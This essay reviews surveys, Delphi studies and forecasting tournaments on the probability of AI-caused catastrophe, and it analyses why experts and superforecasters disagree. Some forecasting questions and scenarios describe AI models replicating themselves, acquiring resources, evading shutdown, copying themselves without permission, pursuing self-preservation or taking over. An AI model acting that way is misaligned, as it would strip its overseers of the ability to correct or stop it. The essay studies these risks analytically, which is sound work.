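In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of describing the danger. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, their team at University College London instead asked 4,260 authors of AI-related papers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories.

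Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, behind hype about AI (5.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, and 1% human disempowerment, so at most about 10% of the answers concerned dangers of this kind. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story.

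The UCL team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the survey question doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. The two surveys may also have reached people with similar views. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 68% of the AI Impacts participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

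Grace's *FAQ* criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are right. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, but only 4,260 (4.3%) finished it and gave usable consent. The concern that sceptics, or worried people, may be missing from the sample applies here at least as much.

The open answers are vague evidence about mechanisms. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but Karanam found that few described a particular case. AI Impacts had asked 1,345 participants to rate eleven more specific scenarios. Misinformation attracted the most extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh, and automation that leaves most people economically powerless ranked ninth.

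Other participants judged how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, so many of the researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance may have been thinking of something other than his six premises.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

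Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants reported how well they knew various concepts and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The study's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" the concept, which understates how familiar they were with it. Their opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation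 to emerge. The clusters were not sharply divided, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety concepts. One such concept is scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

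The data only modestly support that explanation. The strongest published correlation between knowledge of safety concepts and these beliefs is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. About ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They knew the concepts and worried about the risks, so they alone may account for part of the correlation. Thorstad knows the literature on instrumental convergence well but gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, which doesn't fit the pattern.

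Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show an effect. A single excerpt is a weak test, but the result suggests that a quick introduction to the arguments won't end the disagreement.

Opinions about policy are easier to collect, but they reveal less about probability. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In Field's survey, 42% wanted AGI built "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that over half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions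 differed, so the higher figure in the latest survey may not mean that opinion has shifted. Someone could also want a slowdown because they put the chance of extinction at 1%, because they put it at 50%, or because they fear unemployment.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

Much more alarming estimates appeared in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons, and could change their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, with no additional safeguards aimed at AI. The average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in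 18 of the 24 areas, and was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

The result depends heavily on what counts as catastrophic. An outcome reached the top level if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the number in a global catastrophe. The financial threshold is lower still. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year. By that estimate, AI would cross the threshold if it raised the cost by 20% for one year, even if nobody died. A 4% increase would be enough if losses can accumulate over the five years.

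Financial damage alone can make a harm catastrophic on this scale, which probably explains some otherwise surprising results. When the experts assumed that people would adopt pragmatic safeguards, the probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% in five areas, two of which were environmental harm and inequality and unemployment. It is easy to imagine AI's use of electricity causing $100 billion in damage by 2030, though hard to see how it could kill a million people. As the paper describes them, the levels also leave a gap between severe financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin above $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down.

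Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. Experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, or different routes to the same harm, and small changes to the scale could move an area above or below 10%. The 24 areas also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study does not estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, and it does not support treating the risks as independent to calculate one, which would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if 18 risks each had a 10% chance. The study is more useful for comparing risks, provided readers remember how many kinds of harm each rating combines.

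### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the panel in that wave estimated the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity. Experts gave an overall forecast and forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

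| Median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figures imply a risk of less than 0.1% a year in each of the three periods, with no sharp peak around the arrival of very powerful AI. Hubinger's figure for extinction alone, more than 10% within a decade, implies an annual risk more than ten times as high. The Hugging Face intrusion happened a month after this wave closed, so it did not affect these answers.

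The median risk is about five times as high under rapid progress over the longer periods, and about twelve times as high before 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. The comparison doesn't show what a policy of slowing AI would achieve, because a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ from a rapid one in other ways, such as how intensely countries compete.

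Combining the two scenarios requires a probability of rapid progress. If the medians were all one person's forecasts and only these two scenarios were possible, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 figures a 38% chance. One person could not consistently hold both, but the medians can come from different experts, and intermediate rates of progress are possible.

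An earlier wave asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that events most closely matched each scenario. The average for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, objected that nobody could derive a probability from that question, and the institute corrected its report. One expert might answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and another because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it.

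The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both put the chance that it happens by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. For the median expert, this implies about a 16% chance of the event by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

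Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Comparing this forecast with the one for a global catastrophe shows that the panel relied little on extrapolating from smaller disasters to larger ones. A global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as an event at the 50-death threshold, but the median expert thinks it only about 30 times less likely by 2050. If the probabilities followed a power law, events would become less than twice as rare with each tenfold increase in deaths, compared with about 25 times as rare for terrorist attacks. The experts may have overestimated the probability of a catastrophe, or they may expect it to have different causes from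 a power cut or a crashed vehicle.

Experts also disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers unrelated to AI substantial. Two experts could therefore expect the same nuclear war, with AI software advising the generals, and disagree about whether AI caused it.

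The panel's 5% estimate counts only deaths, so it excludes gradual disempowerment and any takeover that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask about one political danger, that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert put the chance of this at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid.

### One median, several mechanisms

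Suppose that a panel has three members, and that each believes in a different mechanism.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual loss of influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose three experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but each attributes all of it to a different mechanism. The median total is 10%, while the median for every mechanism is zero. If new defences make catastrophic misuse impossible, the expert concerned about misuse lowers their total to zero, but the median total stays at 10%. If researchers then prove that a takeover cannot happen, the median total drops to zero. That drop is too large for the second discovery alone, because the first should already have lowered the estimate.

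In a larger panel, the median may not reflect a minority's mechanism at all. If 60 of 100 experts reject takeover and give misuse a 2% chance, while the other 40 give takeover 30%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 13%. If 11 of the 60 adopted the minority's view, the median would rise to 30%, but the mean would rise only to about 16%. Such a split could explain the gap between the 5% median and the 16% mean in the AI Impacts survey, but so could disagreement about likelihood among people who agree on the mechanism.

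Organisers could find out which mechanisms account for each person's estimate by asking for a probability for every mechanism as well as for the total. AI Impacts came close with its question about loss of control, but it put that question and the general one to different people, so no respondent's answer to one can be subtracted from their answer to the other.

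## Structured debate between people who disagree

Survey respondents don't have to respond to one another's arguments. If two of them give different numbers because one has overlooked an argument, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussions twice, first in a large tournament and then with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly.

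### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, other threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' reasons, and the organisers awarded prizes for good explanations. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to pay the winners, so for those questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

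| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

An event counted as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and about six times for a global catastrophe. Opinions also varied widely within the groups. One participant gave extinction from AI a 22% probability, while the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of about 0.09%.

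The groups were closer on how likely a global catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives roughly 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill even a tenth of humanity.

In their written summaries, though, the teams argued at length about whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and they saw no reason for an AI to hunt them down. Others described ways an AI could kill everyone without hunting anyone, such as removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding or cooling the planet to suit its computers. The doubters' point about remote people could be sound and still not change the others' estimates,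 because the others were imagining extinction as a side effect rather than the result of a war.

For smaller catastrophes, the teams mentioned engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines, a military computer virus that starts a nuclear war without its makers' knowledge, and commanders who rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. People with low estimates replied that nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, which addresses the scenario about commanders but not the one about pathogens.

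*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved the other group's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics blamed the format, in which the organisers posed 59 questions and asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes the participant Peter McCluskey, who had forgotten that intelligent people still dismissed recent AI progress as hype and was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped". The choice of experts may also have mattered, since 42% of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

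In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from a factor of nine to six, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 explains little of it. When the deadline for extinction was moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a factor of just over two.

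### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, partly to answer these criticisms. It used adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median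 concerned participant spent 31.

The participants forecast a narrower event than existential catastrophe as this report defines it: human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

| Probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
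|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a final survey each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group had used. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable gap. The sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

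Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, discussed the criticism in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but the results so far give little reason to expect that more time would produce agreement.

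### The search for a question that would move both sides

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Nearly all were about events by the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four.

To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

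H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50%. Suppose the crux has probability *c*, and the person's estimate of catastrophe would become *p*₁ if the answer is yes and *p*₀ if it is no. The share of uncertainty removed is then

1 − [*c* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) H(*p*₀)] / H(*p*).

Someone who starts at 20%, gives the crux a 35% chance, and would move to 28% or 15.7% depending on the answer, loses about 2% of their uncertainty. Few questions did better than that. Here are five of them, with the median answers:

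| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptical: chance of the event | Sceptical: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
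| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Since these are medians, they don't always average back to the group's original estimate.)

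The two groups disagreed sharply about whether the US government would require testing, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Arguing about AI policy in the 2020s would therefore have done little to settle their dispute about that risk.

For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people who reasoned as they did would change their minds. The concerned group would become far less worried if alignment researchers changed their minds, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all. Both responses could be reasonable, because people whose judgement you trust have probably seen good evidence if they change their minds, but you can't infer that about people whose reasoning seems wrong to you.

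Answering the question about whether evaluators at METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find such abilities by the end of 2030 would reduce disagreement between the groups the most. In one pair near the middle of the results, a sceptic started with a 0.2% probability of catastrophe and a concerned participant with 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, the gap would narrow to about 19. The pair's combined forecast of a positive finding was 22%, so the expected gap is just under 22 points, about one point less than before. By the researchers' measure, the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

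Most of that convergence would come from concerned people lowering their estimates after a negative finding. But percentage points understate how much a positive finding would matter to sceptics. Their median would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the ratio between the groups' medians would fall from 250 to 25. The sceptics expected to learn little from the question only because they thought a positive finding was very unlikely.

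The lack of a better crux is partly mathematical, because a consistent forecaster at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later moving to 1% or above. Still, two people who are far apart can have an excellent crux. Suppose one puts catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would move to about 90% if explosive economic growth began by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about growth, and by 2030 they will agree about catastrophe. The participants in the collaboration also disagreed about what each event would imply for the risk, so they lacked a crux of this kind.

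The researchers asked participants how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But when participants imagined that such growth had occurred, ten of the 22 raised their estimate of catastrophe, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Some thought the growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. Members of the same group also disagreed about this.

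None of the near-term questions has reached its 2030 deadline, so it is not yet known which side forecast better. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is relevant to the question about evaluators, but it falls far short of showing that a model can copy itself, gather resources and survive attempts to shut it down. Even a finding that a model can do all three might not settle much, since, as one sceptic noted, it could have each ability in a very weak form. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post also thought one of the detailed criteria much harder than the rest, because meeting it would take a human team of engineers.

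### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
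|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Karger reads this as a disagreement about timing, in which both groups think AI is dangerous but the sceptics expect the danger later. Timing accounts for part of the gap, but the choice of outcome matters more. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 170. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, the medians of 35% and 7.6% differ by a factor of less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the factor to 1.3.

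The two groups' similar totals also reflect different mechanisms. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. For an AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. A government that acted on the thousand-year agreement would still have to choose between preparing for misuse and for takeover.

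### Why the debates did not produce agreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on guests of the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts disputes about AI risk by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. It is about public debate, but its categories also help here. The broader set of outcomes removed much of the definitional dispute but left a large disagreement about facts and causes.

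Part of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world would change. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. Yet the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks could take a very long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and that power in the physical world requires robots as well as intelligence. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Some of these beliefs are testable, because progress in robotics and the adoption of AI can be measured long before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

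The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove their case. One concerned participant said sceptics started from "default success", where catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, while the concerned group started from "default failure", where survival requires several things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares had argued over the same choice of starting point, which can lead people with the same knowledge to hugely different probability estimates.

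One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because history offers no precedent for what they fear. Another replied that such arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the excuse for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument for AI risk is too weak. The reply has some force, but most evidence about those records comes from questions that resolve within about two years. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

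Incentives may have played a part. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for learning what the other side believes, but they can earn the reward without being persuaded. The organisers of the 2023 project paid people by the hour. The commenter who doubted long arguments also thought that AI safety researchers had more to lose than superforecasters by changing their minds, because the researchers' life's work depends on the risk being real.

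The best explanation, though, is that the participants had little new evidence that could distinguish between their rival accounts. They mostly exchanged arguments, many of which the other side already knew. Three concerned participants lowered their estimates within weeks when governments began to respond to AI risk that spring, so they could change their minds in response to events.

Experience in other fields is compatible with this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. People who disagree about AI catastrophe can also run joint studies on questions such as whether models hide their goals, but not on the catastrophe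 itself.

### Conditional trees

If the two sides lack evidence, it helps to know which evidence to watch for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees project, researchers interview experts about which precursors would most change the probability of catastrophe. They then arrange these events in a tree, where each branch represents a different combination of earlier events happening or not happening. At every point, forecasters estimate the probability of the next event and of catastrophe, given the earlier outcomes on that branch.

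A tree can show the effect of combinations of events, which single questions miss. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 1% and gives a 10% chance that an AI model will be caught copying itself without permission. If that happens, the estimate rises to 5%. The forecaster then gives a 50% chance that developers will fail to stop the copies within a month, which would raise the estimate to 9%. If they succeed, it would return to 1%. Someone who had asked only about the copying would have kept the estimate at 5% in both cases. The 2023 collaboration considered its questions one at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would have moved the sceptics.

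In an initial test, eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts for questions from the trees and for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The average tree question about events up to 2030 was nine times as informative about extinction from AI by 2100 as the popular questions. This suggests that the popular questions are poor guides to the risk. The collaboration similarly found that many much-discussed topics, such as near-term economic growth, were not good cruxes. But the test had only eight forecasters, and even the tree questions may tell us little about the risk.

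Both methods also depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. In the 2023 project, concerned participants considered a scenario in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, below their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention.

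## Forecasting records, markets and automated forecasters

If neither side can persuade the other, an outsider could ignore the arguments and trust whoever has the best forecasting record. That requires a way to score probabilities, and some reason to think that people who score well on ordinary questions will also be accurate about catastrophe.

### Calibration and two scoring rules

Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions, and three of the ten events happen. The first gives every event a 30% chance. The second gives 90% to the three that happen and 10% to the seven that don't. The first is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events happened, but her forecasts don't show which events were more likely. The second is slightly underconfident, but her forecasts are far more useful because they separate the events that happened from those that didn't.

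Scoring rules measure both qualities at once. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both scores.

| | 30% for every event | 90% and 10% |
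|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. The rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for someone who gave it 1% and 0.9998 for someone who gave it 0.01%, which is almost the same. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty.

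### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The largest surprises concerned AI. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

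| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes depend on how fast AI improves in general, so a single misjudgement could have caused all four errors, and the evidence probably favours the experts by much less than that.

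Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would also score very well on questions about AI catastrophe in every year before a catastrophe occurred.

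More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

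Forecasters made their biggest errors on mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Even that summer, the best human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

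Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several of them track the same underlying trend, so his list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It also includes forecasts that held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this combination of fast progress in the laboratory and little change in the wider economy. The revenue figures fit that account less well, and so does the share of work tasks done with AI help, which reached 5.7% by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%.

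### Whether errors about capabilities carry over

People who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate the risk, since most routes to catastrophe require capable systems. The forecasters' conditional estimates suggest how much to correct for this. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a global catastrophe by 2050 a probability 2.5 times as high under rapid AI progress as overall. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction rose about fourfold when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070.

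The forecasting record is a good reason to raise the lowest estimates by a factor of perhaps two to five, but it can't close a hundredfold gap between estimates. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

Forecasters could underestimate both AI progress and the risk of catastrophe because they assume that the world changes slowly. If so, participants with poor short-range records should have tended to give lower risk estimates, but the tournament showed no such correlation. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because a minority of the scored questions were about AI. Faster AI progress could also lower the risk in some respects, for example by giving defenders better tools against cyberattacks.

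### How many forecasts it takes to expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a perfect score on ordinary questions might be no evidence of skill at judging very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They then ask how many forecasts each must make for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

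Call the floor ε, so that ε = 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events rarer than the floor, which are a fraction ε of all the questions. On those questions, G's expected penalty exceeds F's by about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Over all questions, the average gap is ε times smaller:

logarithmic: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier: ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Luck has a far larger effect. The score on a single question has a variance of roughly 0.1 under both rules, so an average over *N* questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). Detecting the gap requires *N* on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million and a trillion questions, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

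The estimate ignores constants such as the 1/4. Including them raises the required numbers of questions to about two billion and two trillion. These numbers depend on two features of the example. First, F and G agree on 99% of questions, which makes those questions irrelevant. Second, F and G answer different questions, so one of them may draw easier ones. The next table shows how many questions each forecaster needs if either feature changes.

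| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Different questions, only events rarer than 1% | 100,000 | 23 million |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, only events rarer than 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

(The counts assume that average scores follow a normal distribution, so the smallest ones are rough.)

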